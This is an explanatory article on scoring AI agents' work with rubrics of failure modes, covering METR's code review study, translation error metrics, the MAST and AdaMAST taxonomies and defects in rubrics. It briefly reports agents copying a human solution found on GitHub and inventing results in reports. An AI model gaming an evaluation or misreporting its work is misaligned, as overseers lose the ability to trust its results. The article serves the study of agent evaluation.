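# Scoring AI agents' work with rubrics of named failure modes

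## What a rubric of failure modes is

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. One way to judge its work is to list beforehand the ways that kind of work can go wrong, check each finished piece against the list, and turn the answers into a score. Each named, defined way of going wrong is a failure mode, and the list and its scoring rule together make up a rubric. Teachers have long graded essays with rubrics, and translation companies have counted errors by type and severity since the 1990s. Companies and researchers now use rubrics to evaluate and train AI agents.

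### Five ways a code change can fail

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives a small example in its *Research Update* of August 2025. It took 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the issues to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer can accept ("merge") or send back.

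METR first scored the agent automatically, using the tests that the human authors wrote when they solved the same issues. The agent never saw these tests, and it passed all of them in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then picked one run per issue to review by hand and reviewed 15 of the 18 before time ran out. The reviewers marked each change 0 or 1 on five failure modes and counted it as complete only if it had none of them.

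None of the 15 was complete. The counts in this table follow from METR's percentages:

| Failure mode | What counts as a failure | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The central logic is missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Test coverage | Major parts have no adequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation | Key documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 8 of 9 | 3 |
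| Formatting | Linting, formatting or typing problems | 8 | 3 |
| Other code quality | Verbose, brittle or hard-to-maintain code, or anything else likely to block a merge | 7 | 2 |

(Two of the tasks needed no documentation, so METR left them out of that row.)

The four changes in the last column matter most, because a benchmark that relied on tests alone would have counted them as successes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and the reviewer judged the core functionality of one to be wrong even though it had passed the maintainers' tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four mergeable, compared with 42 minutes across all 15. The failure modes other than core functionality appeared at similar rates whether or not a change passed the tests, so test results seem to be a poor guide to them. But with only four changes in one group,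 a real difference could easily have been missed.

Fifteen changes is a small sample, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in five. METR corrected its first chart, which had shown the zero with no uncertainty. The two projects also hold contributors to stricter standards than much software needs, and METR used a basic agent setup. The model dates from early 2025, so the numbers do not describe current agents. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades much newer agents on the same question of whether a maintainer would merge their changes.

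### The working vocabulary

The outcome is what the agent leaves behind. In METR's study it is a pull request, and in other tasks it might be files, sent messages or changes to a database. The trace is the full record of the run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Both projects in METR's study are public, and METR threw out several runs in which the agent had found the human author's solution on GitHub. A copied solution can look flawless as an outcome, so a grader has to read the trace to catch the copying.

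Each line of a rubric is a criterion, a statement that a grader marks as met or unmet, or rates on a short scale. The grader may be a program, another AI model, or a person, as at METR. A verdict is the grader's decision on one criterion for one run. METR's review produced 73 verdicts (15 changes times five criteria, minus two cases where a criterion did not apply).

A weight is the number of points a criterion adds to the score or, for a penalty, subtracts from it. METR didn't use weights because any single failure was enough to reject a change. Its published scorecards show why most rubrics need them. One change, a function for slicing strings, worked correctly but had all four of the other problems, and METR estimated that repairing it would take 15 minutes. Another, a function that loops over an array, had only three problems but an estimated repair time of 30 minutes. If METR had simply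 counted problems, the string function would have scored worse, even though its estimated repair time was half as long. The repair times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, but a simple count doesn't account for some failures taking more work to fix than others.

Reliability is how far repeated grading, by the same grader or different ones, gives the same verdicts. Validity is how far the score measures what it is meant to measure. Automatic tests are reliable because running them again on the same code nearly always gives the same result. But METR's tests were a poor measure of whether a maintainer could merge a change as it stood, since four of the 15 reviewed changes passed and none was ready to merge. The manual review assessed this directly, but METR published no figure for how often two reviewers agreed, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers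 (METR used maintainers in a 2026 study).

Drawing on decades of research into educational tests, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* that a rubric must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone is not enough. They compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics for agent tasks with a panel's opinion of which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48, the less essential criteria tended to have the heavier weights. Graders using such a rubric could agree on every verdict and still give a good score to work that fails the most essential criteria. The panel consisted of expert personas played by a language model, so the figure of 10 is only as accurate as that model's judgment of what each task required.

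### Essays and translations

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton of the Educational Testing Service had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers, who included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, had no list to grade by and used their own standards. On a scale of nine grades, about 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between readers was .31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for about a tenth of the variation in another's.

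More than half of the variation was random or reflected one reader's taste. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found a common core of agreement on merit and five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences. The assessment writer Suskie (2023) traces the modern rubric to the five factors behind those schools. One factor, ideas, covered their relevance, clarity, quantity, development and persuasiveness. Once a factor has a name, a teacher can ask every reader to mark it separately.

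Educators call a rubric analytic if it gives a separate mark for each criterion, and holistic if the grader weighs everything at once and gives a single mark. Holistic grading is faster but less informative. These terms cause some confusion in AI evaluation. For example, METR called its manual review "holistic" because people judged the whole change instead of running tests on it, but educators would call the review analytic. Many educators would not call METR's list a rubric, because they reserve that word for lists that also describe what weak and strong work look like on each criterion, and call a yes/no list a checklist. People who evaluate AI use "rubric" for both.

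Translation is the closer precedent because its lists consist of errors. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, recount how the industry moved in the late 1990s from reviewers' overall opinions to lists of error types. One widely used list, the LISA QA Model, had 25 types, and another, written for car service manuals, had seven. Reviewers also ranked each error by severity, so that misspelling "receive" counted less than dropping a "not" from a critical instruction. Companies then customised the lists so much that their scores were no longer comparable, and a 99% under one might be a 93% under another. MQM addressed this with a shared hierarchy of issue types, 114 in its 2014 version, from which each user picks the few that a job needs. W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* continues to develop it, and the group's remit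 now includes generative AI.

The arithmetic has carried over almost unchanged into rubrics for agents. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the default multipliers as 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, which makes the whole text unfit for use or risks serious harm. Users can add a weight for each error type, for instance to make accuracy count for more than style in a contract. The basic score is then

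$$100 - 100 \times \frac{\sum (\text{number of errors} \times \text{severity multiplier} \times \text{type weight})}{\text{number of words}}$$

If a 1,000-word text has three minor errors and one major error, and every type weight is 1, the penalty is 3 + 5 = 8 points and the score is 99.2. A buyer of legal translation who tolerates five points per thousand words would reject the text, while a buyer of user-to-user technical help who tolerates 28 would accept it. The second buyer would also accept a text of the same length whose only error is critical, because the penalty is 25 points. This is presumably why many translation systems add a rule that a single critical error fails the text. In a rubric for agents, a criterion that sets the whole score to zero if unmet is called a blocker.

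Another weakness of penalties in proportion to length is that they can be too lenient on long texts. One large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that its evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but wanted to fail a seven-page text at three or four rather than seven.

### What a list adds to one overall mark

Separate criteria make it easier for graders to reach the same result. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, compared the two ways of grading students and found that assessors agreed on 66% of grades under the analytic model and 46% under the holistic one. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was .60 and .41 respectively. Both groups ranked the students in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of .97 and .94, so the analytic model mainly improved agreement on the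 exact grade.

In a larger study of machine translation, the choice of graders seems to have affected the ranking more than the error list did. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error, by type and severity, in the output of ten sources for each of two language pairs. The sources included both human translators and machine systems. A second group of professionals gave each sentence a single mark from 0 to 6. Both groups placed the human translations first, whereas the official Chinese-to-English ratings, which came from crowd workers, had put a human translation last. The two professional groups also ranked the systems in mostly the same order, even though only one group marked individual errors.

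The list of error types showed where systems were weak. One of the best machine systems translating into German was outstanding in accuracy but average in fluency, while another was excellent in fluency but weaker in accuracy. An overall score would have shown only that the first was somewhat better. The machine systems as a group also received more than four times as many penalty points for mistranslation as the human translators did, so a developer could see that mistranslation needed work. However, the graders did not always label errors the same way. One often used the label for awkward style, while another rarely did.

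A list also allows partial credit for work that meets only some of the criteria. METR's percentages imply that six of its 15 changes had three of the five problems, six had four and three had all five. The all-or-nothing rule scores them all zero. That is the right score for deciding whether to merge a change, but it is little help in judging whether a later agent has improved.

The drawback of such a rubric is that somebody has to know the failures in advance. Freitag and colleagues started from an established hierarchy of errors and still had to add a category after a pilot run, for passages too garbled for a grader to pick out individual mistakes. That category carried the heaviest penalty in the final scheme, 25 points, as much as five major errors. METR's fifth failure mode, "other code quality", let reviewers record problems that nobody had listed, and METR warned that its categories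 covered only the most obvious ones. A catch-all category captures more problems, but it leaves each grader to decide what counts as a failure, which the list was supposed to settle.

Some teachers of writing reject traditional rubrics. Bob Broad's *What We Really Value* (2003) argues that such rubrics keep teachers from telling the truth about what they value in student writing. If so, a list written beforehand can leave out part of what experienced graders respond to, and their agreement on the listed criteria would not reveal the omission. Using a bad list does not necessarily lead people to fix it, either. Research for the project that produced MQM found that lists written for one translation job were often adopted across a whole organisation and kept through inertia despite known problems.

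## Finding and naming the failure modes

Evaluators usually read a sample of traces before deciding on categories, so that the list doesn't miss common failures. The method comes from sociology, where Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss proposed it in the 1960s as grounded theory. Researchers who use it build their categories from the material instead of starting with a theory and looking for instances of it. AI evaluators also use some of its vocabulary. "Open coding" means writing free notes on raw traces, a "code" is a category, and "saturation" is the point at which new material stops producing new categories.

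### Reading first, listing afterwards

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a version for agents that write software, building on a guide by Gergely Orosz and Hamel Husain. With a few steps that larger projects add, the procedure goes like this:

1. Sample the traces. Vary the type of task, the outcome, the model version, the length of the run and the tools. Jarmak starts with the 20 most recent failed runs, partly to find out whether the traces record enough to diagnose anything, and then works up to about 100. Some apparent successes belong in the sample, such as runs whose result nobody verified. A sample of known failures contains only what the current evaluation already catches.
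2. Read each trace from the first request to the end, without a list, and note in ordinary words what went wrong and where.
3. Group the notes. Jarmak aims for five to ten groups, each needing a different kind of evidence to diagnose.
4. Write a definition for each group, with an example from a real trace and a rule for telling it apart from its nearest neighbour.
5. Have several people label the same traces separately. They should label from scratch. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in online services, two reviewers accepted or rejected failure labels that somebody else had proposed for 180 cases. They agreed 97.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.53, because both accepted nearly everything and would often have agreed by chance.
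6. Argue out the differences and revise the definitions. If two competent reviewers keep dividing the same cases between "planning" and "retrieval", Jarmak suspects the definitions, which may depend on something the trace doesn't record. Keep the original labels so that later readers can see what changed.
7. Repeat with new traces, and stop when they add nothing.

Stopping at saturation works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. If a failure occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen traces contain no instance of it is $(1-p)^n$. With 100 traces, that chance is about 5% for a failure that occurs in 3% of runs and 37% for one that occurs in 1%. A team can therefore appear to reach saturation without having seen the 1% failure, and if that failure is deleting a customer's database, it may matter more than everything on the list. Jarmak describes the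 figure of 100 traces as an unmeasured choice and cites no controlled result showing that the procedure improves an agent system. The argument for the procedure is mainly that other people can inspect each step.

### MAST

The best-known list built this way is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which a team led from UC Berkeley published in 2025. It covers systems in which several AI agents, each with a role such as programmer or tester, work on a task by messaging one another. Six annotators read about 150 traces without a list, comparing each new failure with those they had already noted, until they stopped finding new kinds. Three people then tested the draft list in three rounds. In each round they separately labelled the same five traces, compared their labels and revised the definitions. The final list has 14 failure modes in three categories, and the labellers' agreement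 reached a kappa of 0.88.

The table below lists nine of the 14 modes. The last column gives each mode's share of all failures in a collection of more than 1,600 traces.

| Category | Failure mode | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes a step that it has already completed | 15.7% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
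| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a stated constraint or requirement | 11.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning–action mismatch | What an agent does doesn't follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent has information that another needs and doesn't pass it on | 0.85% |
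| Task verification | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the work but fails to validate it properly | 9.1% |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | No agent checks the result, or the check covers only part of it | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the goal or exchanged what they needed | 6.2% |

System design accounts for 44% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32% and verification for 24%. In one run the team used as an example, an agent learned from a tool's documentation that the login name had to be a phone number. It didn't tell the supervising agent, which kept trying to log in with the wrong name and eventually gave up. The first agent withheld information, and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification.

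Some failure modes are hard to tell apart. Suppose a tester agent starts a chess program, sees the board appear and approves the program without trying an illegal move. Under the definitions, one reader could reasonably call that an incomplete check and another an incorrect one.

The team also prompted a language model, OpenAI's o1, to label traces. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.58 without worked examples in the prompt and 0.77 with them. The written definitions evidently left out much of what the annotators understood by them, and the examples supplied some of it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a catalogue entry covering 1,242 of these labelled traces, lists o1 as the source of every label. The percentages in the table therefore come from one 2024 model's labels on systems that are now old, so they are a poor guide to which failures a current agent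 will commit most.

### What the agreement on MAST covers

A kappa of 0.88 is very high for a judgment as open as why a run failed, but the three rounds covered only 15 traces, which can hardly have tested the rarer modes. Information withholding, for example, makes up 0.85% of failures, or about one in 118. At that rate, the annotators would expect to see one case only if the 15 traces averaged nearly eight failures each. They could have agreed almost perfectly overall while understanding that mode quite differently.

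A larger study shows how an overall agreement figure can hide one bad definition. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people separately labelled 536 cases of failure in multi-agent systems, using four broad categories that could overlap. Kappa was 0.574 for the exact combination of categories, but only 0.374 for the weakest category, which covered repeated or stalled progress. That category accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels that the final review added. Because the researchers had calculated agreement for each category, they could see the problem, and they added an explicit rule for deciding when progress counts as stalled.

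The other doubt about MAST's figure is that the three annotators had spent the earlier rounds settling their differences and rewriting the definitions together, so they shared some understanding that a newcomer wouldn't get from the written definitions. The team also ran a harder test, in which people labelled traces from systems that hadn't been used to build the list, and kappa was 0.79. That is modestly lower than the 0.88, but it is better evidence. It shows that the categories fit new systems, though if the labellers again came from the team, it doesn't show that outsiders can apply them.

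Two later projects came closer to testing outsiders. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, three graduate students with a background in agent safety received the full definitions and rules and separately labelled 50 traces. Their choice of failure mode matched the benchmark's final label an average of 67.3% of the time. They did better on the source of the risk and the resulting harm, a difference *ATBench* attributes to failure modes with similar meanings. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a second annotator with 14 years' experience in computer science learned the scheme on one set of cases, then labelled a different set, including 150 failures from GitHub, without seeing anyone else's labels or a model's. The project separately reports human–model agreement, with a kappa of 0.81 on the names of the GitHub failures and 0.72 on failures from the research literature.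 Neither project used MAST's list, so these numbers can't be compared directly with 0.79. The second project's design is the one to copy for a list that strangers will have to use.

### Borrowed, local and generated lists

Borrowing a public list of failure modes saves weeks of reading and lets people compare systems. *Agent Failure-Mode Taxonomy (MAST)*, a documentation page for the annotation tool Potato, gives a one-line setting that loads all 14 modes, along with the kappa of 0.88. IBM and UC Berkeley used MAST to diagnose agents on IT-Bench, a test of agents for business IT. But the kappa only measures how well the original graders agreed on the traces they graded, so a team that borrows the definitions still has to measure agreement among its own graders on its own traces.

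A borrowed list may also not fit. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent works for a different person or organisation and keeps its own private information, and compares their failure modes with MAST's. Some had no counterpart in MAST because they arise only when agents have separate employers, private information or separate working environments. Others changed meaning, since an act can be loyal to one agent's employer and a failure from another's point of view. Conversely, three MAST modes could not arise when each agent kept its own record of the conversation. One of them was step repetition, the most frequent mode in MAST's data.

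The mismatch can also distort comparisons. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that can consult a stronger model, and applies MAST to their failed runs. Several of the modes can occur only if agents communicate, so a setup with more consultation gives them more chances to occur. A rubric with a criterion for ignored advice would favour an agent that never asks for advice, because it can't fail that criterion, even if its work is no better.

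The argument for deriving a list of failure modes from a project's own traces rests mostly on experience. Jarmak built a system for annotating experimental runs of coding agents, and its early taxonomy omitted the failure modes that dominated the project's traces. Labelling those traces led to a third revision, which separated failures along more dimensions. This is one engineer's account of one project, and it gives no figures that a reader could check because the published export contains no annotations. It also isn't evidence against borrowing a list, since public taxonomies already covered categories related to the missing ones, and comparing the early list with one of them might have exposed the gap.

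Local lists can at least be applied consistently. *Beyond Fault Localization* developed its codes by open coding, and two of its researchers then separately relabelled all 154 runs in which an agent had blamed the wrong part of the system. Their codes matched exactly on 144 runs (93.5%). Because both researchers co-wrote the paper, the doubt about MAST's annotators applies to them too.

In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) present AdaMAST, a successor to MAST that uses a language model to read traces and write a separate list of failure codes for each agent system. They argue that nobody can name role-specific failures before the roles exist, or foresee every failure specific to a subject. For a system that answers science questions, for example, AdaMAST produced a code for derivations that violate a physical law. The model first reads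 a sample of traces to identify the subject, the agents' roles and recurring behaviour. It then proposes codes under three headings (the surrounding system, particular roles, and the subject matter) and removes duplicates and codes without evidence. Across 203 of these lists, the median length fell from 24 codes to 20 during this process.

Four models then do the job of MAST's annotators. They separately label five traces that the model writing the list has not used, discuss their differences and label again. If their average kappa on broad areas of failure reaches 0.75 and the list covers enough of the failures, the list passes. Otherwise the program merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues say that passing shows only that models can apply the list consistently, and that it takes a separate test to show whether the codes are correct.

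For that test they used TRAIL, a set of 117 traces that four software engineers had labelled with a hand-made list of 20 categories. The same panel of four models labelled the traces once with that list and once with the one AdaMAST generated. Kappa with the engineers was 0.516 for the hand-made list and 0.682 for the generated one, even though the engineers had used the hand-made list. However, these figures cover only three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system failures), and an area counted as present if any one of the four models reported it. When Cemri and colleagues required two models to report it, kappa for the generated list fell to 0.50. A stricter procedure, with quoted evidence and a round of discussion, raised it to 0.725.

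On the 20 detailed categories, the models' agreement with the engineers was only about 0.34, while kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.59 to 0.79. The models shared an interpretation of the categories that the human experts didn't, and comparing the models only with each other would not have revealed this.

The generated lists differ a great deal from one another. Across six subjects, the average pair had an overlap of 0.14, meaning that 14% of the codes in either list appeared in both. When Cemri and colleagues mapped the codes onto a fixed set of general failures, such as looping or breaking the required format, the overlap rose to 0.50. A public list can plausibly supply the general failures they share, but the rest has to come from a source closer to the task.

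The benefit of tailoring the list is less clear. Cemri and colleagues gave a coding agent different guidance for checking its own work on 50 software problems. It solved 25 with no guidance, 30 with free-form reflections, 34 with MAST's list and 35 with its own generated list. Most of the gain over free-form reflection came from having a list at all. In a larger test on 655 mathematics problems, the program that searched for better agent designs reached 87.9% with free-form feedback, 89.5% with MAST and 91.9% with AdaMAST, but each was run only once. When they used failure lists to choose the best of five attempts at command-line tasks, a list generated from mathematics olympiad problems did as well as or slightly better than the list generated for those tasks.

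These experiments measure whether a list helps to improve an agent or choose between its attempts. Scoring also requires each label to be right about the run being graded, so the low agreement on detailed categories is a strong reason not to use a generated list unchecked. A sensible approach is for a person to read a first batch of local traces without any list, and only then use a public taxonomy and a model's proposals to look for gaps. Someone should trace each proposed code back to a real run before adopting it. Starting with the model's list would be faster, but the reader would then tend to see the failures it already names.

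### Every failure, or only the first

In the login example, a grader could record both failures or decide which one caused the run to fail. MAST allows any number of modes per trace. That suits a rubric, in which each criterion gets its own verdict, and it shows which failures occur together. But one early mistake can then be counted several times. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that makes a wrong plan, edits the wrong module, runs a test from the wrong directory and then misreads the result. If the wrong plan led to the other three mistakes, counting four failures exaggerates how much needs fixing. Long runs also collect more labels simply because the agent kept working after it had gone wrong.

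Jarmak's alternative is to record the first failure that materially changed the run's chances of success. The reviewer imagines that the agent had got this step right, with everything before it unchanged, and asks whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way. If not, the step is a plausible root cause. If so, either the step is a symptom or the trace doesn't show enough to decide, and in the second case the reviewer should leave the cause unresolved.

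People find it hard to identify what caused a failure. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed runs. Their first-round agreement, by a measure related to kappa, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed every case until they all agreed, so the unanimous final labels are little evidence that the cases were clear. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found far less agreement when annotators marked the steps that caused a failure. Of all the steps that anyone marked, all three annotators chose 16.2%, exactly two chose 27.8%, and only one chose the remaining 56.1%. The paper concludes that many failures have no single correct cause.

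*Repair or Resample?* offers some evidence that asking annotators for one cause doesn't always produce more disagreement than asking for everything that went wrong. All three of its annotators picked the same point of failure in 396 of the 536 cases (74%), and at least two did so in 96%. All three gave the same full set of categories in only 52%, though that is a demanding standard because one extra label counts as disagreement.

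The two methods serve different purposes, and a team can record both. *Ask Your Advisor* gives each failed run as many MAST labels as apply plus one primary failure mode, and Jarmak likewise allows several descriptive tags with a single root cause. The score uses the full set of labels because every fault affects the user, whatever its cause. The primary label helps the developer decide what to fix first. If two criteria nearly always fail together, the primary labels can also show that the rubric penalizes one mistake twice.

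### How fine to make the categories

Detailed categories give a developer more information, but graders confuse them more often. The ATBench students had trouble telling neighbouring failure modes apart, for example, and AdaMAST agreed with experts less on detailed categories than on broad areas. People revising a list can easily raise agreement by merging categories that graders confuse, even if the distinction mattered, so a higher kappa after a merger may only reflect a less detailed list.

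The better test is whether anyone would act differently on the two categories. MAST separates missing checks from incorrect ones, which helps a developer decide whether to add a check or improve an existing one. A rubric that takes off the same points for both could use a single criterion, that the agent adequately checked its result. Categories can also be too broad. Jarmak gives the example of "reasoning failure", which can cover a bad plan, a sound plan badly carried out, and a misreading of what happened. A grader needs different evidence for each, and a developer who sees only the total doesn't know which part of the trace to look at.

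Analyzing more traces doesn't determine how many failure modes a rubric should include. When Cemri and colleagues generated lists for a set of mathematics problems from 5, 10, 20 and 40 traces, they got 13, 17, 16 and 21 failure modes, and the longer lists were no more useful for improving the agent. In the runs they examined, about a fifth of the failure modes accounted for 60% to 80% of the failures. A short rubric can therefore cover most failures and still have room for a few rare ones with severe consequences.

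Not every named failure mode belongs on a rubric. Cemri and colleagues applied one of their generated lists to 85 runs by a coding agent on tasks that it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The median failed run had four of the listed failures, compared with three for the median successful run. In another experiment, models had to predict whether an agent had solved a mathematics problem. They were much less accurate when they first had to check for each failure on the list, because they found real flaws in runs that still ended with the right answer. A repeated step or a clumsy plan may be worth fixing to save time or money, but whether it should also lower the score depends on what the rubric is meant to measure.

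## Writing criteria that graders read the same way

A criterion based on a failure mode seen in past runs has to work on runs that nobody has read yet, often when used by a grader who did not help write it. Two graders can accept the same definition of a failure and still look for it in different places, or disagree about how bad a fault must be before it counts. Most of the work in writing a criterion is settling such questions before grading starts.

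### Rewriting "the report is accurate"

Suppose an agent must write a report on a company's third-quarter sales from a spreadsheet, and earlier reports have contained wrong numbers. A first attempt at a criterion might be "the report is accurate". Each row of this table adds one thing to that criterion.

| Addition | Wording | What graders can still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| None | The report is accurate. | Which part to check. One grader adds up the totals, and another looks at the explanation for a fall in sales. |
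| One checkable claim | The revenue figures in the summary table are correct. | What to compare the figures with |
| The evidence | Each revenue figure in the summary table matches the Q3 sheet of the sales workbook. | Whether a rounded figure matches, and what to do about a region that the table leaves out |
| A rule for borderline cases | Accept rounding to three significant figures. A missing region, or a figure from another quarter, fails. So does a report with no summary table. | How to apply the rounding rule to an unfamiliar format |
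| Examples | Pass: "$1.24 million" where the sheet has 1,238,900. Fail: "$1.42 million" for the same region. | Cases unlike either example |

The final criterion covers much less than the original. A report could pass it and still give a cause for the fall in sales that the data doesn't support, so the explanation needs its own criterion. "Accurate" combined several separate requirements, and splitting them up makes the rubric longer.

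The evidence a grader needs often lies outside the finished document. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing physics research, grades papers with a reviewer agent that can open the research agent's files. Many of its criteria, such as those on invented results, can only be checked against the trace, the code and the output files. If a criterion doesn't mention those files, the grader may judge by how convincing the paper sounds.

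Even careful wording will leave some cases unclear, so the rubric should also tell graders what to do when they can't decide. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, each criterion is a short true/false statement with a condition for passing. If no criterion fails but the judge finds one ambiguous, the run counts as unresolved and is scored as not passed. This strict rule prevents an agent from gaining credit because a criterion was badly written. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which uses rubrics to train agents, allows a third verdict of "not applicable". For example, a criterion about reading every page of a list does not apply to a run in which the agent never needed a list.

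It also helps if "met" means the same thing for every criterion. On most rubrics, meeting a criterion earns points, but a criterion that names a failure mode is met when the agent fails. "The agent invented a result" can be reworded as "every result in the report appears in the output of a run". With the second wording, the grader also knows to check the run outputs.

### Yes/no questions for each failure mode

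Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, offer a useful model for turning a list of failure modes into questions. They sorted failed agent runs into nine categories by the first failure from which the agent never recovered, and wrote three or four yes/no questions for each category. For an invalid tool call, the questions are roughly these:

- Did the agent try to call a tool with specific arguments?
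- Did the tool report that the call itself was badly formed, for example because a field was missing?
- Is the error something other than a network failure or an unreachable service?
- Is it something other than a CAPTCHA, login page or paywall?

The last two questions rule out the neighbouring categories, "system failure" and "guardrails triggered", and the questions for those categories rule out badly formed calls. A grader who can't decide between two labels therefore has a specific fact to look up.

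The questions for invented information show how to set a threshold. The grader must point to the exact claim, check that nothing the agent had seen by that step supports it, and decide whether the agent relied on it for an action or a wrong conclusion. Harmless wording doesn't count. This threshold suits a search for the cause of a failure, but a rubric for a medical report might drop the last question and penalize any invented fact.

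Three people who separately labelled 30 runs with these categories reached an average kappa of 0.89. This doesn't show how much the questions helped, because Barke and colleagues didn't report a comparison without them and refined the definitions after reviewing the disagreements.

They did run such a comparison with an LLM judge, with mixed results. The judge, GPT-5, already had the category definitions. Adding the questions lowered its accuracy in naming the category by about one percentage point on customer-service runs and raised it by 1.5 to 5.2 points on three other sets of runs. These changes are about as large as the differences between repeated runs of the same judge. In a third of the customer-service failures, the agent didn't ask the user for information it needed, and the judge named none of these correctly. It tended to use "failure to follow instructions or the plan" as a catch-all.

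Barke and colleagues then gave the judge a log of specific rules that the agent had broken, with evidence from the trace. Accuracy on the customer-service runs rose from 29.9% to 47.0%, although the judge still did not catch any cases of missing information. Even with good questions, a judge may need help finding the relevant step in a long trace.

### Nine defects in rubrics

Rubrics also have failure modes. Aich and colleagues collected them in the RubrIc Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), using much the same read-first method that evaluators use for agents. Three experts critiqued 85 rubrics in four rounds, and a language model proposed how to group their critiques.

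The table adapts the examples from RIFT.

| Defect | Task | Flawed rubric | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Summarize a study | The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed | Say what the summary must contain |
| Ungrounded verification | Total 30 invoices | The totals are correct | Give the grader the correct totals and a tolerance |
| Non-atomic criteria | Summarize an article | Ten points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | Score each quality separately |
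| Missing criteria | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Points for tone, grammar and spelling only | Add criteria for the length and the subject line |
| Misalignment | Write a haiku about winter | At least five academic citations | Remove the criterion |
| Rigidity | Write Python code to read a CSV file | The code uses the pandas library | Accept any method that reads the file correctly |
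| Redundancy | Write an essay | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and ease of understanding | Keep one of the three |
| Hackability | Recommend a product | Points for listing ten pros and ten cons | Require each point to be relevant and distinct |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Advise whether to freeze a system for review | Five points for the filename, one for the right recommendation | Put most of the points on the recommendation |

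RIFT classifies subjective language, ungrounded verification and non-atomic criteria as reliability problems because they lead graders to different verdicts. The other six failure modes are validity problems, which needn't cause disagreement. For example, if a rubric inappropriately requires citations in a haiku, graders can still agree that the haiku has none.

Subjective and ungrounded criteria are easy to confuse. "The totals are correct" is clear, but it is ungrounded because the grader can check it only by redoing all 30 invoices. Rewording it wouldn't help, because the grader needs an answer key. Open-ended criteria such as "all facts are true" have the same problem, which can be fixed by narrowing the check to specify which claims to examine, which sources to use and what to do if the sources conflict.

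Rigidity and misalignment also occur in published benchmarks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed hard tasks from more than 30 benchmarks to assemble Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks for agents, and rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One task accepted "0.304" as an answer and rejected "30.4 percentage points", though the instructions did not specify units. In several others the reference answer was wrong. All 16 combinations of model and agent software agreed on a different answer, and a manual check showed that they were right. Some of these tasks use automatic tests instead of written criteria, but they have the same defect, and an agent loses points for good work.

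Criteria can be split too far. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses rubrics for financial documents, warns that breaking a complex report into single facts could produce more than 1,000 criteria. It allows a criterion to group related facts if the criterion has a definite scoring rule. For instance, a risk report can earn one point each for giving volatility, drawdown, Sharpe ratio and beta. Grouping does harm when graders have no rule for scoring a partly complete item.

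Two criteria can be related without being redundant. Suppose one criterion requires valid JSON and another requires certain keys. Output that fails the first also fails the second, but a valid file can still lack the keys, so each criterion adds information. RIFT tests for redundancy by removing one criterion and checking whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. If only the points change, the criterion was redundant. Gandhi and colleagues tell the model that writes their criteria to avoid overlaps, because two overlapping criteria would count one mistake twice.

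### Spotting the defects

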